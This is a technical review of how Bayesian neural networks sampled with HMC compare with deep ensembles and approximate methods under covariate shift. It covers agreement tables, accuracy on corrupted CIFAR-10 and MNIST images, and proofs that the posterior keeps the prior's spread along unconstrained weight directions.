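Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC directly with a deep ensemble on predictive entropy, and the HMC average is less confident. We would expect this if the HMC samples were more varied than the ensemble members, but it would also happen if each sample were less confident than a trained network. The entropy of the averages alone can't distinguish these explanations. Splitting it into the two parts given above would, and requires only the individual networks' predictions.

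### Single samples against their average

The effect of averaging is better evidence of how varied the networks are. A single HMC sample is less accurate than a normally trained network, but the average of the samples is more accurate on ordinary test images than a deep ensemble. Averaging therefore improves accuracy more for HMC samples than for ensemble members.

Some improvement from averaging is expected. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting El Niño, gives the standard reason: the loss is a convex function of the predicted probabilities, so the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average loss of the members. This holds for any set of networks and any test images, including corrupted ones. The HMC average therefore can't have a worse log-likelihood than its samples have on average. It can still be worse than a different method, and convexity alone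 doesn't determine how large the improvement is.

The size depends on how much the networks disagree. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, studied majority voting, in which the ensemble predicts the class that most of its members rank first. Let $E$ be the members' average error rate, $E_{\text{vote}}$ the error rate of the vote, and $D$ the average pairwise disagreement. For ten classes they proved that

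$$\frac{D}{E} \ \ge\ \frac{E - E_{\text{vote}}}{E} \ \ge\ 1.8\,\frac{D}{E} - 2.6.$$

The middle term is the relative reduction in error, which is 0.5 if voting halves the error rate. The result requires a mild condition on the ensemble, roughly that narrow majorities are right more often than wrong, and the ensembles they checked met it. The left-hand inequality means that voting can't reduce the error rate by more than the rate at which members disagree, so a large improvement from voting is evidence of large disagreement. Averaging probabilities is slightly different but usually has a similar effect.

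### The closest thing to a pairwise comparison

Theisen and colleagues also measured $D/E$ for 100 of the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues had published for CIFAR-10 and 100 of those for IMDB. The ratio was above 1 in both cases, so two samples disagreed more often, on average, than a single sample erred. Voting reduced the error rate considerably.

They measured the same ratio for deep ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying network width and batch size. Ensembles whose members still made training errors had ratios above 1, while those whose members made none tended to have much lower ratios, often below 1, and gained less from voting. The ratio was high near the point where the members first reached zero training error and fell quickly beyond it.

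Two HMC samples disagree on more images than one sample misclassifies, and one sample misclassifies more images than a trained network does. Two members of an ensemble with a disagreement-to-error ratio below 1 disagree on fewer images than a trained network misclassifies. If the ensemble in the 2021 comparison had such a ratio, its members varied less than the HMC samples, both in absolute terms and relative to their errors.

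That condition is the weak point of the comparison, because the two sets of networks have different architectures and deep ensembles can fall on either side of 1. The number of networks matters less, since the average disagreement between pairs doesn't systematically grow with the number of pairs. Correlation between successive HMC samples would bias the comparison the other way by making the samples look more alike than independent posterior draws.

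Theisen and colleagues explain the difference by saying that HMC samples don't fit the training data perfectly, since they needn't lie near a minimum of the loss. Some of the variety in the samples may therefore come from this looser fit, whereas in the toy model with one weight $c$ all of it comes from different ways of continuing the same perfect fit.

### How closely other methods match the HMC average

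The averaged predictions of a varied set of networks may still be far from the Bayesian model average (BMA). Izmailov and colleagues measured this gap on CIFAR-10 by comparing the averaged predictions of HMC with those of methods that need less computation.

| Method | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% |
| SGLD | 91.5% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 92.7% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% |

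Mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, does worst here. This is consistent with Fort and colleagues' finding that Gaussians around one solution lack variety. But variety doesn't fully explain the results, because the method closest to HMC is a cyclical sampler, and Fort and colleagues found that a sampler of this type was less varied than a deep ensemble.

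For total variation, where lower means closer to HMC, the ensemble scored 0.115, SGLD 0.110 and SGHMC without cycles 0.109. The preprint's text wrongly puts the ensemble ahead of both on CIFAR-10, contradicting the paper's own table. The published abstract claims only that ensembles are "similarly close to HMC as standard SGLD" and closer than standard variational inference, which fits the numbers. An early draft said more harshly that the methods that need less compute "fail to match" HMC's predictions. One HMC chain agrees with the other two on 94.0% of the images, only 2.5 percentage points more than the ensemble agrees with HMC.

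Differences of about a point between methods deserve little weight. In *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022) trained an ensemble of 50 networks with the same architecture and compared it with the published HMC samples. Agreement was 92.5% and total variation was 0.100. They attribute the difference from the original ensemble's results to their training procedure, which sets weight decay according to the Bayesian formulation and doesn't stop training early. The change in total variation was larger than the gap between the original ensemble and SGLD.

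### The HMC samples as a yardstick

Balabanov and colleagues were mainly interested in ensembles of networks trained with dropout. Each member makes a single prediction at test time, with dropout still on. They argue that training with dropout favours wide regions of weight space where small random changes do little harm, and that these regions represent the posterior better. MultiSWA, another method in the comparison, is an ensemble in which each member's weights are averaged over the later part of training.

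| | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Total variation | Agreement, CIFAR-10-C | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep ensemble | 92.5% | 0.100 | 79.8% | 0.206 |
| MultiSWA | 92.3% | 0.116 | 80.2% | 0.209 |
| Dropout ensemble | 94.1% | 0.080 | 83.1% | 0.164 |

On CIFAR-100, the dropout ensemble agreed with HMC on 77.2% of the images and the ordinary ensemble on 71.4%.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the dropout ensemble matches HMC about as well as the HMC chains match each other. This is partly a result of tuning, because Balabanov and colleagues openly report that they chose the dropout rate to reproduce the HMC results. Agreement with HMC is also a limited measure, because once a method is as close to HMC as one chain is to the others, a higher score may reflect only noise in the reference.

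On corrupted images, no method gets that close. The ordinary ensemble's agreement with HMC is nearly 13 percentage points lower than on ordinary images, and the two methods give different answers for one corrupted image in five. The dropout ensemble is closer to HMC on corrupted images but less accurate than the ordinary ensemble. It classified 76.3% of them correctly, compared with 78.5% for the ordinary ensemble and 71.1% for HMC. A good score for approximating the posterior is therefore a poor reason to trust a method under covariate shift. The same caution applies to scores from the NeurIPS 2021 competition on approximate inference, which also used HMC samples as the reference.

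Adding members to an ordinary ensemble wouldn't necessarily bring it closer to HMC. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* notes that an ensemble doesn't converge to the posterior as it grows, because its members all lie at local modes. Balabanov and colleagues used a test problem small enough to show this, with two-dimensional inputs, two classes and a network with two hidden layers of ten units. They used 1,024 ensemble members and 8,000 HMC samples, so chance plays almost no part in the results. On one of their three datasets, the ensemble agreed with HMC on 98.3% of inputs from the square containing the training data, with a total variation of 0.028. Over a square ten times as wide, agreement fell to 95.2% and total variation rose to 0.075.

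## Accuracy on ordinary and on shifted test data

The HMC average and a deep ensemble predict different classes for about one in five of the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. The ensemble is right more often in those cases, so its overall accuracy on the corrupted images is six percentage points higher. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, HMC is more accurate by about one point.

### The ResNet-20 comparison

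Izmailov and colleagues used the same ResNet-20 and unaugmented training images for every method. They tuned each method's main settings for validation accuracy, without using corrupted images. They tested HMC, a single network, an ensemble of 50 networks, mean-field variational inference and four small-batch samplers. Of the samplers, SGLD adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps, and SGHMC also adds momentum. The other two are cyclical SGHMC and a preconditioned version of it, which rescales the steps separately for each weight.

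The table gives mean accuracy over three runs of each method. For HMC, a run seems to be one chain of 240 samples. The CIFAR-10-C figures average over 16 corruption types at five intensities, which makes 80 altered copies of the test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 70.91% | 18.7 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 76.99% | 11.5 |
| Single network | 83.44% | 71.04% | 12.4 |
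| SGLD | 89.32% | 78.80% | 10.5 |
| SGHMC | 89.38% | 78.20% | 11.2 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.63% | 76.43% | 13.2 |
| Cyclical SGHMC, preconditioned | 87.46% | 73.42% | 14.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 75.40% | 11.1 |

On ordinary test images, averaging the predictions of multiple networks improves accuracy a lot, but the choice of which networks to average matters less. HMC is 6.2 percentage points more accurate than the single network and only 1.2 points more accurate than the deep ensemble. Cyclical SGHMC matches HMC's accuracy with a small fraction of the computation.

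On corrupted images, HMC has the lowest accuracy in the table. It scores 6.1 points below the ensemble, a gap much larger than the standard deviation between runs (0.9 points for HMC and 0.4 for the ensemble). But HMC is effectively tied with the single network, which scores 0.13 points higher with a standard deviation of 1.8. In their conference slides, Izmailov and colleagues called HMC BNNs "terrible" on corrupted data. Averaged over all corruptions, HMC is about as accurate as one ordinary network, which is still a poor result for a method that uses 240 posterior samples.

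The most surprising comparison is with SGLD, which approximates the same posterior as HMC, with the same prior. On ordinary images, its accuracy is within 0.4 points of HMC's. On corrupted images, it is 7.9 points more accurate than HMC and the best method in the table, a difference that the ordinary test results don't predict.

Izmailov and colleagues note in their follow-up paper on covariate shift that earlier research found that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data usually do better on related shifted data too. The seven methods in the table other than HMC roughly follow this pattern. A straight line fitted to their accuracies predicts about 78% for HMC on CIFAR-10-C, seven percentage points above its actual accuracy.

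The comparison is slightly unfair because the single network and the ensemble members had a weight decay of 10, which corresponds to a prior variance of 1/10, whereas HMC had a prior variance of 1/5. The ensemble members are therefore approximate MAP solutions for a somewhat different posterior. This mismatch is unlikely to be the main cause of the BNN's poor performance under shift, because the BNN still does badly in the follow-up experiments, where the weight decay and the Gaussian prior match.

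HMC's lead on ordinary data extends beyond CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues found that it also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100, with 40 samples from each of three chains, and on the IMDB film reviews. On five small regression datasets, HMC generally matched or beat the alternatives, which did not include a deep ensemble. The exception was Boston housing, where two methods had slightly smaller average errors but clearly worse log-likelihoods.

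HMC does less well on calibration for ordinary images. The single network is overconfident and has the worst ECE. All the averaging methods tend to be underconfident, and on CIFAR-10 the deep ensemble and variational inference come closest to the right level of confidence.

### Which corruptions do the damage

Averages over the 80 test sets hide large differences between them. When Izmailov and colleagues plotted each corruption type separately, HMC had poor accuracy on most of them, and in most cases the average of all 720 samples was less accurate than a single network. This is consistent with a tie in the table, because HMC is six points more accurate on clean images and falls behind as the corruption gets stronger.

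The most extreme example, from the follow-up paper, is pixelation, which redraws an image in coarse blocks. At the highest intensity, the BMA has an accuracy of 44%, against 69% for the MAP solution. That is a drop from clean images of about 45 points for the BMA and about 14 for the MAP solution. Izmailov and colleagues describe these images as still clearly recognizable, so the failure can't be explained by the corruption destroying the information.

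The ResNet-20 BNN is most vulnerable to noise and blur. Across the individual corruption types, SGLD and preconditioned SGHMC behave more like the deep ensemble than like HMC. Older benchmark results in which a small-batch sampler does well under corruption are therefore weak evidence of how the posterior it approximates would do.

To study the effect on a smaller problem, Izmailov and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and added Gaussian noise to the test digits. All methods were about equally accurate on clean digits. At a noise level of 3, a single trained network classified nearly 60% of the digits correctly, compared with only about 20% for a single HMC sample. HMC therefore does poorly partly because its individual samples are very sensitive to noise, which averaging has to compensate for.

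### Smaller networks and more kinds of shift

In the follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues used networks small enough that one chain took 1.5 to 3 hours on eight processors rather than days. They tested the same fully connected architecture and a small five-layer convolutional network on MNIST, and only the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They again used full-batch HMC, running one chain of 100 iterations per experiment and discarding the first ten iterations. The deep ensembles had ten members.

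The BNN used two standard priors, a Gaussian and a Laplace, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than the Gaussian. The results reported for each prior are the best from a search over scales, so a careless choice of scale is unlikely to explain them.

Ninety samples are few, but more would probably not have changed the overall result. In a check on MNIST and six of its corruptions, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,200 changed the accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points. This check does not show whether a second chain would have produced the same results.

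The table gives results for the fully connected network on MNIST, including mean-field variational inference. (The published table labels the clean column CIFAR-10, but the text makes clear that it is MNIST.)

| Test set | MAP | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
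| Change of scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Canny edges | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The three methods are within 0.6 points of each other on clean digits. Average accuracy over the six corruptions is 64.6% for MAP, 67.0% for variational inference and 52.5% for HMC. Most of the gap between HMC and MAP comes from noise and brightness, where HMC is more than 27 points behind. HMC is no worse than MAP on the striped digits, though both do badly.

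The failures are even larger with the convolutional network. With added brightness or fog, the BNN with the Laplace prior is about 10% accurate, the level of random guessing among ten digits, while the deep ensemble stays above 90%. Mu and Gilmer found these corruptions fairly easy for an ordinary convolutional network. The effect of noise depends on its type. Gaussian noise reduces the accuracy of the BNN with the Gaussian prior to 32.7%, while impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to black or white, leaves it at 90.7%.

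The BNN was most competitive on shearing, scaling, rotation and translation, which move or deform the whole digit. Ordinary networks show the reverse pattern on MNIST-C, where Mu and Gilmer found that they suffer badly from a simple shift in position. The BNN therefore seems to have a separate weakness rather than just a greater sensitivity to every difficult image.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the small convolutional BNN was more accurate than both the MAP solution and the ensemble. At the fourth of five corruption intensities, it was less accurate than the MAP solution on most of the 18 corruption types tested, including all four kinds of noise. The same pattern appears in two quite different architectures, so it is less likely to be caused by something specific to the ResNet-20 or its FRN layers.

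The remaining tests used undamaged images from other datasets. When the MNIST networks classified photographed house numbers from SVHN, the convolutional BNN was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than both the MAP solution and the ensemble. The fully connected networks all did about equally well. When the CIFAR-10 networks classified photographs from STL-10, the BNN beat the MAP solution but did significantly worse than the ensemble.

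Izmailov and colleagues are right that the BNN loses to MAP, a single network, under many kinds of shift, but there are exceptions. The BNN keeps some of its advantage over a single network on STL-10, which consists of natural photographs, as the training data does. It also beats a single network on Shift-MNIST, where the training images contain a misleading cue. It loses to the deep ensemble more consistently than to MAP.

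### Log-likelihood and calibration under shift

A BNN is meant to represent uncertainty, so lower accuracy may be acceptable if its confidence falls accordingly. Log-likelihood depends on the probability given to the right class, so a less accurate method can still score better. Suppose a single network classifies 60 of 100 badly corrupted images correctly, giving the right class a probability of 0.95 on those and 0.01 on the other 40. Its mean log-likelihood per image is −1.87. An average of many networks classifies 50 correctly, giving the right class a probability of 0.6 on those and 0.15 on the other 50. Its mean log-likelihood is higher, at −1.20.

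Izmailov and colleagues measured log-likelihood and ECE for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at corruption intensities 1, 3 and 5. On both measures, the BNN was better than the MAP solution on average, but much worse than the deep ensemble at high intensities. Under impulse noise and pixelation at intensity 5, it was worse than even the MAP solution on both.

The ResNet-20 results are less favorable to the BNN. At intensity 5, its log-likelihood is slightly worse on average than the single network's. Its ECE is better than the other methods' on some corruption types and worse on others.

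The averaging makes the BNN's confidence more appropriate in many cases, but a deep ensemble also averages, and it classifies more images correctly. A cautious prediction is useful when an image is truly ambiguous. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good representation of uncertainty shouldn't make predictions very uncertain when the image is still easy to recognize.

### Are closer approximations less robust?

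Izmailov and colleagues concluded more generally from the ResNet-20 results that a more faithful approximation of the posterior can be less robust to covariate shift. They suggested that good performance on corrupted images may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly. If so, much of the earlier evidence in favour of Bayesian methods under shift would also be evidence that those methods approximate the posterior poorly.

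The next table uses their own figures for a rough test. It lists each method's agreement with HMC beside its accuracy on corrupted images, ordered from least to most agreement on ordinary images. The last row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

| Method | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 85.5% | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Variational inference | 88.8% | 75.5% | 75.4% |
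| Cyclical SGHMC, preconditioned | 91.0% | 79.7% | 73.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 79.3% | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| SGHMC | 92.0% | 79.0% | 78.2% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 92.7% | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| HMC, one chain | 94.0% | 86.0% | 70.9% |

The last column mostly rises from the top of the table down to SGLD, then falls. If a closer match to HMC generally meant less robustness, the column would fall all the way down. Across the seven methods other than HMC, the rank correlation between agreement on ordinary images and accuracy on corrupted ones is about +0.7, whereas the claim implies a negative correlation. Seven methods are too few for much confidence in that number, and it partly reflects general quality, since accurate methods tend to agree with each other.

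Agreement on corrupted images gives a different result. Its correlation with accuracy is only about 0.2 over all seven methods, but −0.9 without the single network and variational inference. The second figure is weaker support for the claim than it appears, because differences in accuracy limit agreement. HMC classifies 70.9% of the corrupted images correctly and SGLD 78.8%, so they must disagree on at least 7.9% of them. Any method that does much better than HMC on these images is bound to agree with it less. Agreement on ordinary images is a fairer test because this problem is smaller there.

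The best evidence for the claim comes from SGLD, SGHMC and cyclical SGHMC, which have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, between 89.3% and 89.6%. From SGLD to cyclical SGHMC, agreement with HMC on ordinary images rises by 1.1 points and accuracy on corrupted images falls by 2.4 points. HMC fits the trend, with much lower accuracy on corrupted images than any of the three. This pattern is suggestive, but the difference in agreement between SGLD and SGHMC is about as large as the variation between runs.

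On ordinary images, preconditioned SGHMC agrees with HMC less than the deep ensemble, SGLD and SGHMC do, and it is less accurate than all three. Its total variation from HMC is 0.111, slightly better than the ensemble's 0.115 but no better than that of SGLD or SGHMC. Izmailov and colleagues nevertheless cite it, together with the plain cyclical version, as a closer match to HMC that is also less robust. The simplest reading is that preconditioned SGHMC did somewhat worse overall.

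Variational inference is also an exception to the general rule that methods further from HMC are more robust. It is the furthest from HMC of the averaging methods, but it is less accurate on corrupted images than the ensemble and three of the four small-batch samplers. It loses slightly fewer points of accuracy than the ensemble between ordinary and corrupted images, but SGLD loses fewer still. On MNIST, though, variational inference is at least as accurate as HMC on all six corruptions in the earlier table, so the rule holds for those two methods.

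On ordinary images, the dropout ensemble of Balabanov and colleagues matched HMC about as closely as one HMC chain matches the others. But on corrupted images, its accuracy was more than five points higher than HMC's and only slightly lower than that of their ordinary ensemble.

Careful HMC samples from this posterior do badly on corrupted images, while several cruder methods do well. There is much weaker support for a general rule that methods become less robust as they approximate the posterior more closely. Robustness seems to depend on which features of the posterior a method fails to reproduce, and a single closeness score doesn't capture that. Good accuracy on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence that an approximation is poor.

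### Checks on other data

The full-batch results described so far come from two papers, both coauthored by Izmailov and Wilson, on small images of digits and common objects. Balabanov and colleagues re-evaluated the published samples, which checks the scoring but not the sampling. Later comparisons cover other data and newer networks, but most don't include HMC.

The broadest study is Sørensen, Richter and colleagues' *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (October 2026). They trained networks to label each four-second window of a recording as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They used 169 day-long recordings of ordinary laboratory mice for training and five other groups of animals for the shifted tests, including mice with narcolepsy, mice recorded in other laboratories, and rats. These shifts arose naturally, and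 several things often changed at once, such as the laboratory, the equipment and the person who labelled the data.

The study compared nine approximate methods with a MAP solution on two architectures: U-Sleep, a convolutional network from human sleep research, and CNN-GRU, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers. The main measure was macro F1, the average across sleep stages of a score that penalizes both missed windows and false labels. The table shows five of the nine methods. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the successive weights of one network late in training. The ensembles had ten members.

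| Method | U-Sleep: F1, ordinary | F1, shifted | Log-likelihood, shifted | CNN-GRU: F1, ordinary | F1, shifted | Log-likelihood, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 89.7 | 76.0 | −0.481 | 90.5 | 77.1 | −0.423 |
| Variational inference | 90.5 | 79.6 | −0.415 | 90.8 | 77.4 | −0.390 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | −0.362 | 91.2 | 78.7 | −0.375 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | −0.376 | 91.8 | 78.8 | −0.361 |
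| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | −0.299 | 91.3 | 79.7 | −0.347 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | −0.311 | 91.9 | 78.9 | −0.352 |

Averaging improved results modestly on ordinary recordings and more on shifted ones. The deep ensemble had the best mean log-likelihood under shift with both architectures. Sørensen and colleagues nevertheless rank MultiSWAG first overall, because they rank the methods within each group of animals and then average the ranks. Rescaling the MAP solution's confidence helped much less than averaging, improving the U-Sleep log-likelihood from −0.481 to −0.460.

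Some of these gains are uncertain, and not every method helped. For the MAP solution with U-Sleep, the 95% interval for F1 on shifted data is ±4.4 points. The intervals for the ensembles are probably too narrow, because Sørensen and colleagues drew overlapping ensembles from a pool of 20 networks. A last-layer approximation reproduced the MAP results, and one variational method scored slightly below MAP on shifted data with U-Sleep.

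The model averages were also often better at detecting shifted recordings. Sørensen and colleagues used predictive entropy to tell them from ordinary ones and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For U-Sleep, this area rose from 0.72 with MAP to 0.83 with MultiSWAG. The averages were no better at predicting where two human scorers would disagree.

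None of the nine methods is HMC. The closest is SGLD, which started from the MAP solution here, so its samples may well have stayed near it. The study adds evidence for deep ensembles under natural shifts in a very different kind of data, but it does not test whether an accurate posterior average would fail on sleep recordings as it does on corrupted photographs.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also compares deep ensembles with ensembles of approximate Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) rather than with HMC, which it calls highly impractical because of the computation required. The BNN ensembles did better than deep ensembles on out-of-distribution measures but worse on ordinary data. HMC showed the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10, which is another reason not to treat results from faster approximations as evidence about the posterior itself.

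*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) also leaves out HMC. It compares a single ResNet-18, dropout, a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble, which uses fewer resources than a deep ensemble and whose members share most of their weights. The deep ensemble did best, with 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but at the highest corruption intensity its accuracy fell to 57.5% and its ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.206. Deep ensembles are more robust than the alternatives in these comparisons, but they are still often wrong and badly calibrated under heavy corruption.

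*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) includes HMC in experiments that measure numerical prediction error and how often the true value falls inside the predicted range. Combining ten HMC runs from different starting points gave no considerable improvement over one run on either measure. This fits the 2021 finding that extra chains add little on ordinary test data, but the experiments did not compare HMC with ordinary deep ensembles on corrupted images.

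## Why the posterior keeps the prior's spread in unconstrained directions

Some pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in every training example. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images, training and test sets together. In a fully connected network, each of these pixels has a weight to every neuron in the first hidden layer. The MNIST network of Izmailov and colleagues has 256 neurons in that layer, so 16,640 of its weights, about 6% of the total, have no influence on any training prediction.

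An unconstrained direction is a combination of weights that can change without changing any prediction on the training data. The simplest example is a dead pixel's weight, which can take any value without any change in the other weights. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the posterior matches the prior in such directions, and they see this as the fundamental cause of the BNN's poor performance under shift.

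### The proof for a dead pixel

Neuron $j$ in the first hidden layer computes

$$z_j = \phi\Bigl(\sum_i x^i w_{ij} + b_j\Bigr),$$

where $x^i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $b_j$ is a bias and $\phi$ is the activation function. Let $W_{\text{rest}}$ stand for all the network's weights except $w_{ij}$. Lemma 1 needs three assumptions:

- Pixel $i$ is zero in every training image.
- The likelihood depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on the training images.
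- The prior factorizes, so that $p(W) = p(w_{ij})\,p(W_{\text{rest}})$.

The proof then takes four steps.

1. For every training image $x_k$, the term $x_k^i w_{ij}$ is zero whatever the value of $w_{ij}$. By the first assumption, then, the output $f(x_k, W)$ depends only on $W_{\text{rest}}$.
2. By the second assumption, the likelihood also depends only on $W_{\text{rest}}$, so $p(\mathcal{D}|W) = p(\mathcal{D}|W_{\text{rest}})$.
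3. Bayes' rule and the third assumption give
$$p(W|\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}|W_{\text{rest}})\,p(W_{\text{rest}})}{Z}\; p(w_{ij}).$$
4. Since $p(w_{ij})$ integrates to 1, the constant $Z$ is exactly what makes the fraction integrate to 1. The fraction is therefore the posterior of $W_{\text{rest}}$, and the posterior of $w_{ij}$ is $p(w_{ij})$, its prior.

The lemma doesn't require a Gaussian prior or a particular activation function. Adding any number of training images would leave the distribution of $w_{ij}$ just as wide, provided the pixel stayed black in all of them. Randomly shifting the training digits would move strokes onto some of the dead pixels and violate the first assumption, but the HMC experiments didn't use this augmentation.

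Statisticians knew the general fact long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, showed that a proper prior always makes a Bayesian analysis possible, even when the data can't determine some of the parameters, but that the prior and posterior are identical for some quantities. A flat prior on a parameter that the data can't determine doesn't integrate to 1, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) cites a result that the joint posterior is then improper too, so there would be no distribution to sample from.

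The third assumption is needed because the data can constrain a weight indirectly if the prior correlates it with other weights. Suppose the prior gave $w_{ij}$ a correlation of 0.9 with the weight of a neighbouring pixel, and the data determined the neighbour's weight exactly. The variance of $w_{ij}$ would then fall to 19% of its prior value, although the dead pixel had supplied no information. Standard BNN priors rule this out by treating all weights as independent.

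Earlier work on failures of Bayesian averaging mostly concerned models that contain no good solution, where the posterior contracts onto a bad one. Izmailov and colleagues point out that a good solution exists here, because the MAP solution holds up much better under shift. The problem is a lack of posterior contraction, which is the narrowing of the posterior relative to the prior as data arrive.

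### From dead pixels to any linear dependence

Pixels that are always black are easy to find and remove. Other unconstrained directions are harder to spot. Suppose two pixels vary from image to image but always equal each other. A neuron then receives

$$w_1x^1 + w_2x^2 = (w_1+w_2)\,x^1,$$

so the training data constrain the sum of the weights and leave their difference free. To find the posterior of the difference, change to the coordinates

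$$u = \frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{w_1-w_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Because $w_1^2+w_2^2 = u^2+v^2$, if the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\alpha^2$, so do $u$ and $v$. The likelihood depends only on $u$, so by Lemma 1, $v$ keeps its full prior variance in the posterior.

If the data determine the sum of the two weights very precisely, each weight keeps only half its prior variance, and their correlation is close to −1. Comparing the prior and posterior one weight at a time would show moderate contraction in both but miss that the difference between them does not contract at all.

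Proposition 2 extends this to any linear dependence. Suppose every training input satisfies

$$c_1x^1 + c_2x^2 + \dots + c_mx^m = c_0$$

for some fixed constants, which means that all the inputs lie in one hyperplane. Suppose also that the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and the same variance $\alpha^2$. The proof turns the hyperplane into a dead pixel:

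1. Add an extra input that always equals 1, with the bias as its weight. Every extended training input $\tilde x_k$ is then at right angles to the vector $\tilde c = (c_1,\dots,c_m,-c_0)$. Rescale the constants so that $\tilde c$ has length 1.
2. Choose a set of perpendicular unit vectors that begins with $\tilde c$, and make them the columns of a matrix $V$. Since $VV^\top = I$, the first layer's computation is unchanged if we rewrite it as $\tilde xW = (\tilde xV)(V^\top W)$.
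3. The first entry of $\tilde x_kV$ is $\tilde x_k\cdot\tilde c = 0$ for every training input. In the rotated coordinates, it is a dead pixel.
4. For each neuron, the rotated weights have prior covariance $\alpha^2V^\top V = \alpha^2I$, so they are still independent Gaussians with variance $\alpha^2$.

Lemma 1 now applies to the first rotated weight. For every neuron $j$, the combination

$$\sum_i c_iw_{ij} - c_0b_j$$

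has the posterior $\mathcal N(0,\alpha^2)$, the same as its prior, and is independent of all the other directions.

The rotation also covers normalized inputs, which Izmailov and colleagues used. Subtracting one common mean from all pixels turns black into a nonzero constant, so Lemma 1 no longer applies directly. Proposition 2 still does, because a change in the bias can offset a change in a dead pixel's weight. The 65 dead pixels still give each neuron 65 unconstrained directions.

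Only the last step of the proof requires the Gaussian assumption. A Laplace prior depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which a rotation can change, so Proposition 2 does not hold exactly under that prior, though Lemma 1 still covers dead pixels. The likelihood remains flat along the free direction. If the weights of two equal pixels must add up to 0.1, a Laplace prior makes every split with both weights between 0 and 0.1 equally probable, and other splits less probable. The posterior therefore keeps a spread that the data can't reduce, but the shape of that spread depends on what the weights add up to.

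Linear dependence matters because the first layer forms linear combinations of its inputs. If the second pixel were always the square of the first, and the first varied enough, no linear combination of the two would be constant, so the first layer would gain no free direction. Other architectures are sensitive to other kinds of dependence. Izmailov and colleagues analyzed a model that multiplies powers of its inputs, $\prod_j (x^j)^{w_j}$, in which a constant product of powers creates a free direction.

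### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer reuses a small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. The weight in a filter's top left corner multiplies a dead pixel at one position and a pixel in the middle of the digit at another. The training data therefore constrain that weight, so dead pixels alone don't create unconstrained directions.

A convolutional layer computes the same thing as a fully connected layer applied separately to every patch of the image. For a $K\times K$ filter on an image with $C$ colour channels, each patch is a list of $K\times K\times C$ numbers. Proposition 3 replaces the set of training images with the set of all their patches, including any padding around the edges. If all the patches lie in one hyperplane, the same rotation gives a filter weight whose input is always zero, so its posterior equals its prior.

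This condition is much harder to meet. The MNIST network has $5\times5$ filters, so each patch has 25 values, and the 60,000 training images contain about 47 million patches. A single linear equation would have to hold for all of them, and almost certainly none does, because the patches contain so many different stroke shapes. But neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the patches vary little in some directions, such as a fine chequerboard pattern. For convolutional networks, the explanation depends on these nearly constant directions, which the proposition does not cover.

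### The weights that HMC samples

To compare the theory with actual samples, Izmailov and colleagues projected the first-layer weights of the fully connected network onto the principal components of the MNIST training images, for both the HMC samples and the MAP solution. These components are perpendicular directions in input space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. A component with zero variance gives a constant linear combination of the kind in Proposition 2. For the convolutional network, they used the principal components of the $5\times5$ patches.

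Along the low-variance components, the HMC weights had almost exactly the prior's distribution, while the MAP weights were close to zero, where weight decay pushes them. This held for both architectures and for priors of different widths. The spread of the HMC samples changed with the prior's width, so the match is less likely to be a coincidence.

The difference is also visible in individual neurons. When Izmailov and colleagues drew a hidden neuron's 784 incoming weights as an image, the HMC sample looked like random noise all the way to the edge. The MAP solution had clear structure, with weights near zero around the edge.

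Slow mixing is unlikely to explain the wide spread. In an exactly unconstrained direction, the only force on the simulated particle comes from the Gaussian prior, and HMC's trajectory length was chosen for this case. HMC should therefore sample these directions well even if it moves slowly through the rest of the posterior. The projection result is thus more trustworthy than one might conclude from the mixed R-hat values for the weights.

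### Nearly constant directions

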